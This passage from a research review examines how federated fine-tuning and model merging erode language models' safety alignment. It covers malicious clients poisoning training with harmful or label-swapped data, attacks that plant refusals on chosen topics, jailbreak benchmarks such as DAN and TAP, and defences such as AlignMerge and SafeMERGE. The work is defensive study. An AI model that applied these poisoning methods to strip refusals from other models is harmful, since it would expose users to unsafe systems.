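of its score without an attack. For Llama with LMSYS-Chat, k = 0.1 gives 21.6, 14.3, 9.9 and 6.9 at the four malicious shares, close to the measured scores. For Qwen with LMSYS-Chat, k = 0.42 gives 60, 48, 37 and 28, a looser fit. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from Tao and colleagues. The values of k come from fitting the same scores they are meant to explain, and other curves might fit four points just as well. But a small k is plausible, because every example a malicious client holds teaches compliance with a harmful request, while few of an honest client's conversations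 contain a refusal.

Tao and colleagues do not say whether they started from base models or from versions with safety training. They probably used base models, because they write "Llama3.1-8B" and "Qwen2.5-7B" without the "Instruct" that both developers add to the names of their aligned versions, and because Ye and colleagues, whose design they follow, used a base model. If so, the falls in safety scores mostly measure safety that the models failed to learn. Qwen may be a partial exception, since it scored 20 points higher than Llama after training on the same honest data and so probably had some tendency to refuse from the beginning.

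Their tables also happen to indicate how much scores vary by chance. For each model and honest dataset, they list the federation without malicious clients twice, once beside the BeaverTails results and once beside the MaliciousGen results. The choice of harmful data cannot affect a federation with no malicious clients, so the two entries look like repeats of the same experiment. They differ by at most 1.2 points on MD-Judge and 2.5 on Rule. Scores may vary more in attacked federations, since the number of malicious clients drawn also changes from run to run, but Llama's 55-point fall at a 20% malicious share is far larger than these differences.

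The effect of malicious clients on helpfulness depends on the honest clients' data. Llama's MT-Bench score with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails rose from 2.72 with no malicious clients to 3.34 when half were malicious. With WildChat, it fell from 4.17 to 3.88. Qwen's scores show no clear trend in either setting. Tao and colleagues graded the answers with GPT-5-mini, which did not exist when Ye and colleagues ran their tests, so the two studies' MT-Bench scores are not comparable.

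### Attacks on aligned chat models

In late 2024, Li and colleagues published an early result on models that already refuse harmful requests. They attacked LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained each model on medical questions or mathematics problems in a federation of 15 clients, and plotted the attack success rate over 20 rounds with zero, one and five malicious clients.

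The simulations also compared LoRA with two methods that train far fewer parameters. (IA)³ multiplies some of the model's internal signals by learned factors. LayerNorm tuning trains only the scaling factors in the model's normalisation layers, which keep the signals within a stable range. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LoRA trains 40 million parameters, (IA)³ 0.6 million and LayerNorm tuning 0.3 million.

With LoRA, the attack success rate rose from below 4% to more than 70% by round 20 in most cases. With (IA)³ and LayerNorm tuning, it typically ended between 40% and 60%.

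LoRA was also the only method that improved accuracy on medical questions for all four models, while the other two sometimes reduced it. Li and colleagues therefore suggest a trade-off, in which the method that learns the task best is also the easiest to attack. But LoRA trained about 70 times as many parameters as (IA)³, and all three methods used the same learning rate, which may not have suited the smaller ones. The smaller methods may have learned less of everything, including harmful answers. Either way, they offer little protection. Changing only 0.004% of the parameters of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat still led to an attack success rate of 40%, which is a severe loss of alignment.

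The exact figures in the study come from a separate set of runs with Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, LoRA, twelve honest clients and three malicious ones. After 20 rounds of plain averaging, the results were:

| Honest clients' data | MedQA accuracy | MetaMathQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9% | 80.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| MedQA | 64.5% | 71.1% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
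| MetaMathQA | 26.2% | 83.5% | 49.5% | 36.1% |
| Six clients with each | 59.5% | 82.8% | 77.5% | 77.4% |

In each federation, the model improved at the honest clients' task but lost much or most of its safety alignment. A hospital group that tested the model only on medical questions would not have noticed the loss.

Every federation in this set of runs included malicious clients, so the table alone does not show how much of the rise came from ordinary fine-tuning. In the same study's tests of defences, the best defence held the attack success rate on AdvBench to 3% or less in the MedQA and MetaMathQA federations while the honest clients kept training. The honest data therefore caused very little of the rise in those two federations. There is no such evidence for the mixed federation, because every defence failed there.

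The attack was much less effective when the honest clients held mathematics problems, and Li and colleagues do not explain why. The model from that federation had also lost more than half of its accuracy on medical questions, so it may have become worse at answering anything other than mathematics. If so, some of its replies to harmful requests would count as harmless only because they were poor. Checking how coherent the replies were would show whether this happened, but the study did not do so.

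These models' alignment collapsed in fewer rounds than Ye and colleagues used, but the training was also more intense. By round 20, each client had taken 1,000 local steps at a learning rate of 0.001. In Ye and colleagues' ten-client federations, an average client took about 300 steps over the whole run, and the learning rate started at 0.00005. Fewer local steps or a lower learning rate might have slowed the damage, but would probably also have slowed learning of the medical task.

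### After the malicious clients leave

Li and colleagues also tested malicious clients that took part only at the beginning. Nine honest clients trained three of the aligned models on MedQA with LoRA, and three malicious clients joined them for rounds 0 to 5. The attack success rate rose to as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench within those rounds. The honest clients then trained alone for about five more rounds, and the rate did not change significantly. It fell only when the server brought in clients with safety data for the last few rounds.

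That matches the linear model's prediction for honest clients whose data contain no refusals. Medical exam questions are probably about as close to refusal-free as real data get.

However, five rounds are too few to rule out a slow recovery. If the honest clients had exerted a weak pull towards refusing, with c = 0.02 and h = 0.5 in the notation of the linear model, only about 5% of the lost refusals would have returned in five rounds, too few to see in a plot. The experiment also doesn't cover honest clients with chat logs or safety examples, which should restore refusals faster. Repeating the experiment with such data over 50 or 100 rounds would be worthwhile.

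If the damage persists, removing a malicious client halfway through training does not repair the model. The server would need to restore a copy saved before the attack or train the model on safety data. Persistence also matters when the clients are phones, most of which take part only once. Each malicious phone would have only a small effect, but the effects could add up over rounds if nothing reversed them.

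### Refusals on chosen topics

Malicious clients can also distort alignment in the other direction by teaching a model to refuse questions it should answer. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* reports such an attack on Llama-2-7B in a federation of ten clients over 30 rounds. The honest clients held general instructions and a few safety examples. The malicious clients trained on refusals of harmless questions about a chosen topic or from a chosen group of users. The targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

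With one malicious client, the global model refused an average of 58.75% of questions on the targeted topics, and fewer than 10% on other harmless topics. When the malicious client also changed its local training objective, the refusal rate on the targeted topics rose to 66.25%.

Two malicious clients made the model refuse 95% of questions about the Democratic Party, but it also refused 13% of questions on other topics. With the changed training objective, the figures were 98% and 2%.

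Standard tests would hardly have revealed the attack. With two malicious clients, the MD-Judge score fell from 95 to 92.5 and the MT-Bench score from 4.23 to 4.20. This is unsurprising, because these malicious clients push the model towards refusing, as the honest clients' safety examples do. To detect the attack, the server would have to test the model with harmless questions on many topics and compare the refusal rates, since it wouldn't know which topic the attacker had picked.

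A single malicious client had a large effect both here and in the WildChat federation of Ye and colleagues, but these results do not show that one kind of attack is easier than the other. The two experiments differed in the honest clients' data, the amount of local training and the measure of success, and the refusal attack targeted a single topic instead of refusals in general.

### Gaps in the designs

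The studies that trained malicious clients on harmful data did not test a small malicious share in a large federation. Their lowest share was one client in fifteen, and the runs with 50 and 100 clients had 15 and 30 malicious ones. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* tested shares as low as 1%, but its malicious clients taught the model to refuse. In a federation of thousands of phones, an attacker might control 1% of the clients or fewer. If the curve fitted to Llama's scores with LMSYS-Chat still applied at 1%, the MD-Judge score would fall modestly, from about 76 to 69. But this estimate extends the curve far below the shares that Tao and colleagues measured, and it assumes that the honest clients' data contain some refusals. If they contain none, then under the linear model even a 1% share would eventually eliminate refusals.

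The clients' roles are also more clear-cut than they would be in practice. Except in the staged run, each client is malicious throughout training or not at all, and in the federations modelled on chat logs, malicious clients hold only harmful examples. An attacker trying to avoid notice might mix harmful examples with ordinary ones or join only occasionally. That would weaken the attack, but these experiments do not show by how much.

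The evidence is less independent than one would expect from the number of studies. Ye and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Tao and colleagues all trained malicious clients on BeaverTails and tested the result on AdvBench. Tao and colleagues also built their simulation on the code of Ye and colleagues. The only other list of harmful requests the three studies used was JailbreakBench. The attack clearly works on AdvBench's requests, across models from four developers. It is unknown how far the attack extends to kinds of harm that the malicious data do not cover.

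Little is known about how the damage develops during training. Ye and colleagues and Tao and colleagues give safety scores only for the final model, after 100 rounds. Li and colleagues plot curves, but over 25 rounds at most. It is therefore unclear whether refusals usually decline steadily or hold for many rounds and then collapse, as the backdoor results of Zhao and colleagues suggest they might. The answer would affect whether a server that tests the model every ten rounds could stop training in time.

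Most research groups could easily score the saved model every few rounds and repeat each attack with several random seeds, because these simulations take little compute. One of the 100-round federations that Tao and colleagues ran with Llama3.1-8B took 2 hours and 35 minutes, and Ye and colleagues did all of their training on a single consumer graphics card.

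## Simulations without malicious clients

Refusals can also weaken in a federation where every client is honest. Some clients may hold harmful examples without knowing it, as in a federation that Zhu and colleagues simulated. Harmless data can also weaken refusals, but the detailed evidence for this comes almost entirely from centralised training, in which one party holds all the data, so it may not apply to federations.

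### Harmful examples that nobody noticed

Zhu and colleagues imagine clients such as a developer debugging vulnerable code or a phone that stores emotional emails. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an aligned model small enough for a phone, for 100 rounds with ten clients, two of which the server drew each round. The clients held about 16,000 prompts in total, 40% of them harmful. If the prompts were split equally, a client took about 267 local steps each time the server drew it.

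The clients trained on preferences instead of single answers. Each example consists of a prompt x, a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x) ] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to a reply, π₀ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The error falls as the model comes to favour the preferred reply more strongly than the frozen copy does. A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy.

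The harmless pairs came from a public set of instructions with better and worse answers. For most of the harmful pairs, Zhu and colleagues took hh-rlhf, a set of reply pairs ranked by people, and swapped the labels so that the rejected reply became the preferred one. They also used harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench with compliant replies.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, attack success | 10.8% | 30.8% |
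| TAP, attack success | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| DAN, attack success | 83.56% | 78.51% |
| XSTest, compliance with unsafe prompts | 24.0% | 44.0% |
| XSTest, compliance with safe prompts | 92.8% | 97.2% |

TAP is an automated attack that keeps rewording a request until the model complies. The DAN ("Do Anything Now") test consists of 1,405 fixed prompts, many of which ask the model to play a character who has no rules.

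Attack success on AdvBench nearly tripled, but 71 fewer DAN prompts succeeded. The starting model already complied with most DAN prompts, so there were few refusals for training to remove. The trained model may also have become worse at following long role-play instructions, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this. They give no range across repeated runs for any of these scores. The trained model also complied with more of the safe XSTest prompts, so part of the change may be a general increase in compliance.

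The 20-point rise on AdvBench is much smaller than the 82-point rise Li and colleagues found when a fifth of the clients in their MedQA federation were malicious. DPO discourages the model from moving far from the frozen copy, which might explain some of the difference, but the models, data and training settings also differed.

Swapped labels are a questionable stand-in for the data that unaware clients hold. A person's emails or chat logs may well contain harmful text, but they rarely record someone choosing a harmful reply over a safe one. The closest natural case is probably a user who gives refusals a thumbs-down and harmful answers a thumbs-up. Swapping the labels also teaches the model to prefer replies that people rejected for other reasons, such as being wrong. That could explain why the model scored 33.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with the poisoned data and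 45.8% with harmless pairs only.

The 40% share is also high, above even the 30% in Ye and colleagues' main attack. Zhu and colleagues don't cite any measurement of how much harmful material real clients hold, and they didn't test a lower share. Their result is best read as a stress test, though a smaller share might still matter, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' backdoor experiments.

It is also unclear how much of the damage came from the harmful examples. When clients discarded everything a small classifier flagged as harmful, attack success on AdvBench still reached 25.6%. Either the classifier missed many harmful examples, or the harmless pairs caused much of the rise. A run with only harmless pairs would settle this, but Zhu and colleagues describe one only for the unaligned base version of the model.

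Harmless pairs improved the safety of the base version. Its attack success rate was 62.8% before training and 58.7% after poisoned training, so the harmful examples had little effect. With harmless pairs only, the rate dropped to about 15.8%, according to Zhu and colleagues. The same data can therefore make an unaligned model safer, so it is risky to infer the effect on aligned models from experiments with base models.

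### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Safety training appears to act mainly on the first few words of a reply, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues. A model usually refuses if its reply opens with an apology and helps if it opens with agreement. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data teaches the model to start answering at once, and this change in the opening words can be enough to remove a refusal.

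Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this in reverse. They took models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning on harmless data and made every reply start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Without further training, this reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% for one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% for another. The models could evidently still refuse, but no longer began their replies with a refusal on their own.

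Another explanation is gradient conflict. A gradient gives the direction in which the parameters would have to change for an error to rise fastest, and training moves them the opposite way. After one small training step of size η on a task, the error on safety examples changes by about

−η (g_task · g_safe),

where the g's are the gradients of the two errors. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the safety error rises. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that this product is mostly negative even for harmless mathematics and programming data. It also finds that safety gradients occupy only a few directions, while task gradients spread over many, which makes some interference likely.

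Guo and colleagues tested the effect of conflict with safety by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, either drawn at random or chosen for having the least conflict. They repeated this with two versions of the model that they had given extra safety training. One method of choosing examples compared each example's gradient with that of a harmful dataset. The other, from *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), identified examples with unusual gradients. The table gives attack success on HEx-PHI, another list of harmful requests.

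| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, by similarity to harmful data | Least conflict, by outlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflict reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, by up to 29 points, but attack success was still at least 52% in every case. So conflict makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it. Guo and colleagues write that random and low-conflict examples do comparable damage, which understates the 29-point gap. Smaller gaps in the table may be noise. Elsewhere in the same study, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples produced attack success rates of 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6% on the three models, which differ by up to four points from the figures for random examples above.

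Even a task that does not oppose safety can damage it by moving the parameters away from where safety training left them. For a small move Δθ, Guo and colleagues approximate the departure from the aligned model's refusals as

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher matrix, measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each direction. The damage grows with the square of the distance and is greatest along the most sensitive directions. For safety, the single most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity they measured, compared with 27% for science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity of one component in the last layer rose 11.2-fold for safety and 1.2-fold for science.

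They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a pathway near the model's output, but their most striking evidence for this is weak. Copying the last layer's activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words over compliant ones. Because that activity determines the next word almost directly, copying it would have given much the same result wherever the damage was.

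The damage may also come late in fine-tuning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* follows Qwen3-8B as it is fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. It measures drift as how far the parameters have moved in the direction that training on harmful data would take them. Most of the drift came early, while a safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. The score dropped below 1 after the drift had slowed. If the same happens in federated fine-tuning, a server that tests refusals only in the early rounds could miss most of the damage.

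In that run, the parameters hardly moved in the direction that further safety training would push them. This fits the finding in *AsFT* that changes along the line between an unaligned and an aligned model preserve safety, while changes perpendicular to that line quickly degrade it.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old task when it learns a new one. After the researchers trained safety-aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code, attacks on the models succeeded more often.

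"Forgetting" may be too strong a word, because refusals return easily. Guo and colleagues trained on 100 harmless examples, then needed only ten safety examples to bring attack success back to 0%. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the parameter space instead of erasing it. A few clients with refusals in their data might therefore offset much of the damage from the rest.

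### Which harmless data do the most damage

Data from different fields, all harmless, can have very different effects. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, trained LoRA adapters for three aligned models on four harmless datasets. They asked each model 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 that automated attacks had altered to get past refusals. These are the shares of unsafe replies from Llama-3:

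| Training data | Plain questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 36.7% |
| Singapore culture | 4.1% | 29.0% |
| Science and technology | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Python code | 4.3% | 73.4% |
| Medicine | 15.3% | 95.8% |
| Medicine, answers reformatted | 4.5% | 70.3% |
| Medicine, answers reformatted, role-play removed | 3.0% | 45.7% |

After training on the Python data, the share of unsafe replies to altered questions doubled, while the score on plain questions hardly changed. Testing with plain questions alone would not have revealed this damage. For Mistral, unsafe replies rose even on plain questions, from 16.0% to 41.2% after medical training and to 46.7% after science training.

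The form of the training data affected safety, as did its subject. Li, Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite the medical answers as itemised lists without changing their meaning, and they removed instructions to play a role such as a doctor. Together, these changes prevented most of the damage to Llama-3. The Singapore data contained thousands of answers with phrases such as "as an AI", which may cue the identity the model learned in safety training. When the researchers removed these phrases and rewrote the answers in the style of the medical data, the rate of unsafe replies to plain questions rose to 39.3%. Adding role-play raised it to 64.2%.

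A server that cannot read its clients' data could still give them all the same answer template and forbid role-play instructions. Nobody appears to have tested this in a federation, and a template that protects one model may not protect another. For example, reformatting the Python data raised Qwen2's share of unsafe replies to plain questions from 3.2% to 5.7%.

Narrow data can also be more damaging than varied data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Llama-2-7B-Chat became more harmful after training on 100 similar, list-style questions from one cluster than after training on 100 examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. With Alpaca, its harmfulness score rose from 0% to 56.3% on the list-style examples and to 40.7% on the others. With Dolly, it rose to 68.7% and 52.3%. Models were also up to 10.33 points less harmful after fine-tuning if they had learned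 to refuse from the safety examples least like the fine-tuning data rather than from the most similar ones.

A single client's data are often narrow in this sense, because a clinic or a law firm handles the same kinds of document repeatedly. Local training on such data might weaken the model's refusals more than training on a varied pool would. The damage to the global model would depend on whether the clients' updates reinforce each other or cancel out when averaged.

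Clients may also work in different languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated the same 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages. They used LoRA to fine-tune six aligned models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each language separately, and tested them with SORRY-Bench in English and in the training language. The table shows how often three of the models complied with the harmful requests in English.

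| Model | Before training | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The fall for Qwen may not be an improvement, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its quality was deteriorating.

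Testing only in English can miss a loss of safety alignment. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B-IT complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, although training in other languages generally made it comply with fewer in English. The operator of a server with Portuguese-speaking clients would need to test refusals in Portuguese, even if the model's developer had tested them thoroughly in English.

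The results also suggest that the size of the drift is a poor warning sign. In five of the six models, training in English shifted the internal representations of harmful and harmless requests the most, yet often changed compliance the least. Training in other languages caused smaller shifts but larger changes in behaviour, towards compliance in some models and towards refusal in others.

Hawkins and colleagues trained every model in a single language, whereas a multilingual federation would average adapters trained in several. Their experiments don't show whether the effects of Hindi and Portuguese would add up in such an average. Translation quality may also have affected the results. Native speakers judged 17% of the Irish examples they checked to be inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

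### Learning rate, batch size and local steps

Training settings can matter as much as the data. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the loss of safety in harmless fine-tuning often comes from poor settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off. They cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, while maintaining task performance. They trained Llama models on Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA, and identified unsafe responses by matching keywords, which has the same weaknesses as the Rule score.

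The learning rate mattered in other experiments too. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005, though the examples had been chosen because they were damaging. Batch size had a less regular effect, with the greatest harm at sizes between 10 and 20.

Harsh training settings may also have exaggerated some of Guo and colleagues' results. When they trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 Alpaca examples, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Few developers would release such a model. With LoRA, the score fell only to 65.3% after training on the same examples.

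LoRA also protected refusals at first. These are the attack success rates after training on Alpaca:

| Starting model | Before training | 100 examples, all parameters | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all parameters | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

With LoRA, five passes through 100 examples took about 20 training steps, and five passes through 5,000 took nearly 800. A federation is closer to the longer run, since the global models of Ye and colleagues and of Li and colleagues went through 1,000 or more successive local steps. LoRA's protection in short runs therefore gives little reason to expect a federation to stay safe, although Qwen lost few refusals even after 5,000 examples.

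In a typical federation, the server can set the learning rate, batch size and number of local steps for every client without seeing any data. These settings may be the easiest safeguards for it to apply. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 4, which is aggressive even for LoRA, while Guo and colleagues used 0.0002 and 32.

Averaging client updates changes the effect of these settings. If steps are small, ten clients that each take ten steps move the global model about as far as ten steps with a batch ten times as large. Centralised training at the original batch size would take 100 steps to use the same examples. For the same number of passes through the data, federated training might therefore move the model less and preserve more refusals. That advantage would shrink if federated training needed more passes to learn the task.

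The start of local training may need particular care. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* recommends raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps with its protective training method, because early steps can break alignment before the protection takes effect. In Ye and colleagues' federations, each client trained for only ten steps per round. Clients that restart their optimiser every round could repeat these risky early steps many times.

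Kim and colleagues also propose keeping a running average of the parameters during training, which holds the model closer to its starting point. A server could do the same with the global model across rounds, whereas FedAvg alone averages only within a round.

### Do federations lose refusals on harmless data?

Li and colleagues also plotted attack success for federations without malicious clients, but they give no values for these runs. They write that attack success rose substantially during training, especially with malicious clients. It is unclear from this description how much it rose without them.

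In the MedQA federation where the server's defence stopped the attack, attack success on AdvBench stayed at about 1% while accuracy on medical questions rose from 56.9% to 63.6%. This is more precise, though indirect, evidence that a model can learn a harmless task through federated fine-tuning at a high learning rate and still refuse plain harmful requests.

This run supports only narrow conclusions. Li and colleagues suspect that MedQA was already in the newer models' original training data, because these models improved less than the older LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Familiar data produce smaller updates, so private records that were not in a model's training data might weaken its safety more. MedQA also has short answers, whereas the medical data that weakened Llama-3's refusals contained role-play. Finally, Li and colleagues tested only plain requests. Such tests can miss weakened safety. Llama-3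 passed one after training on Python code, even though it had become much easier to attack.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on the same harmless data both centrally and in a federation, then compared its refusals. Zhu and colleagues' abstract mentions safety "comparable to centralized baselines", but their results include no centralised run. Ye and colleagues' federations without malicious clients started from a base model with little alignment to lose, and those of Tao and colleagues probably did too. The lack of a direct comparison is the central gap in the evidence, because without one nobody can say whether federated training preserves refusals better or worse than centralised fine-tuning.

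Federated fine-tuning could either reduce or increase the loss of safety alignment. Suppose that each client's update has one part that all clients share and another that is independent of the other clients, and that the two parts do equal damage as measured by ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. Averaging ten clients preserves the shared part but cuts the damage from the independent part to a tenth, so the average does 55% of the damage of a single client's update. This is only an illustration, and the benefit would be smaller if all clients' data taught the same habit of answering directly. However, clients with narrow data may do more damage locally, client drift may add to it, and small losses may accumulate over a long run.

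A research group could run the missing experiment cheaply by training one aligned model on the same harmless data in three ways: centrally, in a federation with the data split evenly, and in a federation where each client holds one subject or language. The group should compare the resulting models at equal task accuracy, since a model that has learned less from the data will probably also have lost less of its safety alignment. Testing refusals throughout training, with both plain and altered requests, would also show whether the late collapse seen in centralised training happens in federations.

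## Evidence from merging separately trained models

Model merging combines the weights of several models after developers have fine-tuned them separately, with no further training. For example, merging a medical model with a programming model can produce one model that does both jobs. If all the models started from parameters θ₀, and fine-tuning changed those of model k by Δₖ, the simplest merge is

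θ = θ₀ + Σₖ λₖΔₖ.

When the weights λₖ add up to one, this is the same calculation as a single FedAvg step. The federated studies report safety scores only for the global model, but merging studies can also score each model before the merge, which helps separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the earlier training.

Models are merged only once, whereas a federation averages its clients' models many times. Clients start each round from the latest average, so later training can repair a bad average or make it worse. Merged models have also usually moved further apart before they are combined. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) mostly trained for 500 steps before merging, whereas clients took 10 steps between averages in Ye and colleagues' study and 50 in Li and colleagues'.

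Merging often uses different combination rules from FedAvg, too. TIES, for example, discards small changes and resolves disagreements about sign before averaging. Unlike FedAvg, merging can also subtract a model's changes by giving them a negative weight. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting the change made by safety training can turn a safety-tuned model back into an unaligned one.

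### Diluted refusals and damaged refusals

Averaging safe models with an unsafe one can weaken their refusals, leaving the merged model safer than the unsafe model but less safe than the others. Averaging could also damage refusals that every model had, which would make the merged model less safe than any of the originals. Removing the unsafe model would solve only the first problem. To tell the two problems apart, a study has to compare the merged model with the least safe original.

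In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods transfer a model's misalignment along with its expertise. As a remedy, they proposed using machine-written safety examples when choosing how to combine the models.

Merging an aligned model with its unaligned base version has a similar effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, varying each version's share from 10% to 90%. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as the base version's share grew and levelled off near the base version's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so merging made the models less safe without adding hazardous knowledge.

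There is less evidence that averaging damages refusals shared by all the models. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merged models descended from aligned Llama-2 models still refused nearly all plain AdvBench requests. However, *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that individually safe models can produce an unsafe merge if an attacker has prepared for it.

Some simple mathematics suggests when accidental damage is possible. Let h(θ) be the harmfulness of a model with parameters θ. If h is convex in the region between the models, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, then

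h(Σₖ λₖθₖ) ≤ Σₖ λₖh(θₖ).

The average then cannot be more harmful than the most harmful of the merged models. Averaging can damage refusals that the models share only if h is higher somewhere between the models than at any of them. This is probably less likely within one federated round than in a merge, because clients start from the same point and take few steps. This reasoning applies only to exact averages, because averaging the two matrices of a LoRA adapter separately can produce a model that does not lie between the clients' models.

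### A constraint on the merged model

In *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) claim that individually safe models can merge into a highly misaligned one. They credit this finding to Hammoud and colleagues, who did not test it. The paper's method, AlignMerge, limits how far a merge can move in directions that matter for safety.

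AlignMerge starts from an aligned model θ₀ and looks for the change δ that minimises

Σₖ λₖ‖δ − Δₖ‖²_G + a‖Pδ‖²_F + b[max(0, q_min − q(θ₀ + δ))]².

The first term keeps the merged model close to the models it was made from. Here ‖x‖²_G means xᵀGx, and G is a Fisher matrix, which Guo and colleagues used to measure sensitivity, calculated for ordinary tasks. F is a similar matrix calculated from safety examples. P keeps only the part of δ that lies in the few directions where F is largest, so the second term penalises movement in those directions. The third term adds a penalty only if the alignment score, q, falls below a chosen minimum, q_min. The constants a and b set the strength of the two penalties.

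Without the penalties, the best δ is the weighted average of the Δₖ, whatever G is, so AlignMerge is ordinary averaging plus two corrections. In a single direction with task sensitivity g and safety sensitivity f, the first two terms leave a fraction g/(g + af) of the average change. If g = 9, f = 4 and a = 1, 69% of the change remains. The second term shrinks changes that strengthen refusals as much as changes that weaken them, and only the third term depends on whether a change makes alignment better or worse.

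For q, Roy and colleagues use the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which measures how clearly the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe examples separate into two clusters. They merged a safety-tuned model with specialised models in five model families. These are some of the results for LLaMA-3 8B:

| Model | AQI (higher is better) | Toxic replies | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
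| Instruction-tuned starting model | 0.62 | 18.4% | 73.5 |
| Safety-tuned model | 0.78 | 6.1% | 69.2 |
| Specialised model 1 | 0.55 | 25.8% | 79.1 |
| Specialised model 2 | 0.57 | 24.1% | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 0.59 | 22.7% | 78.4 |
| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3% | 79.6 |
| AlignMerge without the second term | 0.70 | 14.7% | 79.1 |
| AlignMerge without the third term | 0.71 | 13.9% | 79.0 |

The plain average was less toxic than either specialised model, so averaging diluted the toxicity. Both specialised models had already become more toxic than the starting model before the merge, so Roy and colleagues' figures do not show safe models merging into an unsafe one.

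The safety-tuned model contributed less than its share might suggest. The merged model's measured toxicity was 22.7%, four points above the 18.7% mean for the safety-tuned model and the two specialised ones. Averaging may weaken refusals disproportionately, but unequal merging weights could have the same effect.

AlignMerge reduced toxicity to 8.3% with little loss of reasoning ability, and removing either penalty made the result clearly worse. Across the other four model families, toxicity averaged 23.4% for plain averaging and 8.9% for AlignMerge. However, one of the merged models had been tuned for safety, which may explain why the result was much safer than the starting model. In a federation where no client contributes refusals, the same constraint could at best preserve the starting model's safety. Toxicity is also a looser measure of safety than attack success rate, because a model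 can comply with a harmful request in polite language.

### Checking one layer at a time

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair a fine-tuned model by changing only the layers that fail a test. A "layer" here is one weight matrix with a LoRA adapter. For each layer, the method subtracts the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned version. The difference, V, represents what alignment training changed. The method then calculates

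C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖ and ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW),

where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to the layer, ‖V‖ is the overall size of V, and cos compares the directions of two matrices while ignoring their size. A high ρ means that fine-tuning mostly moved the layer in directions that alignment training had also used. This fits the finding in *AsFT* that perpendicular changes do the most damage.

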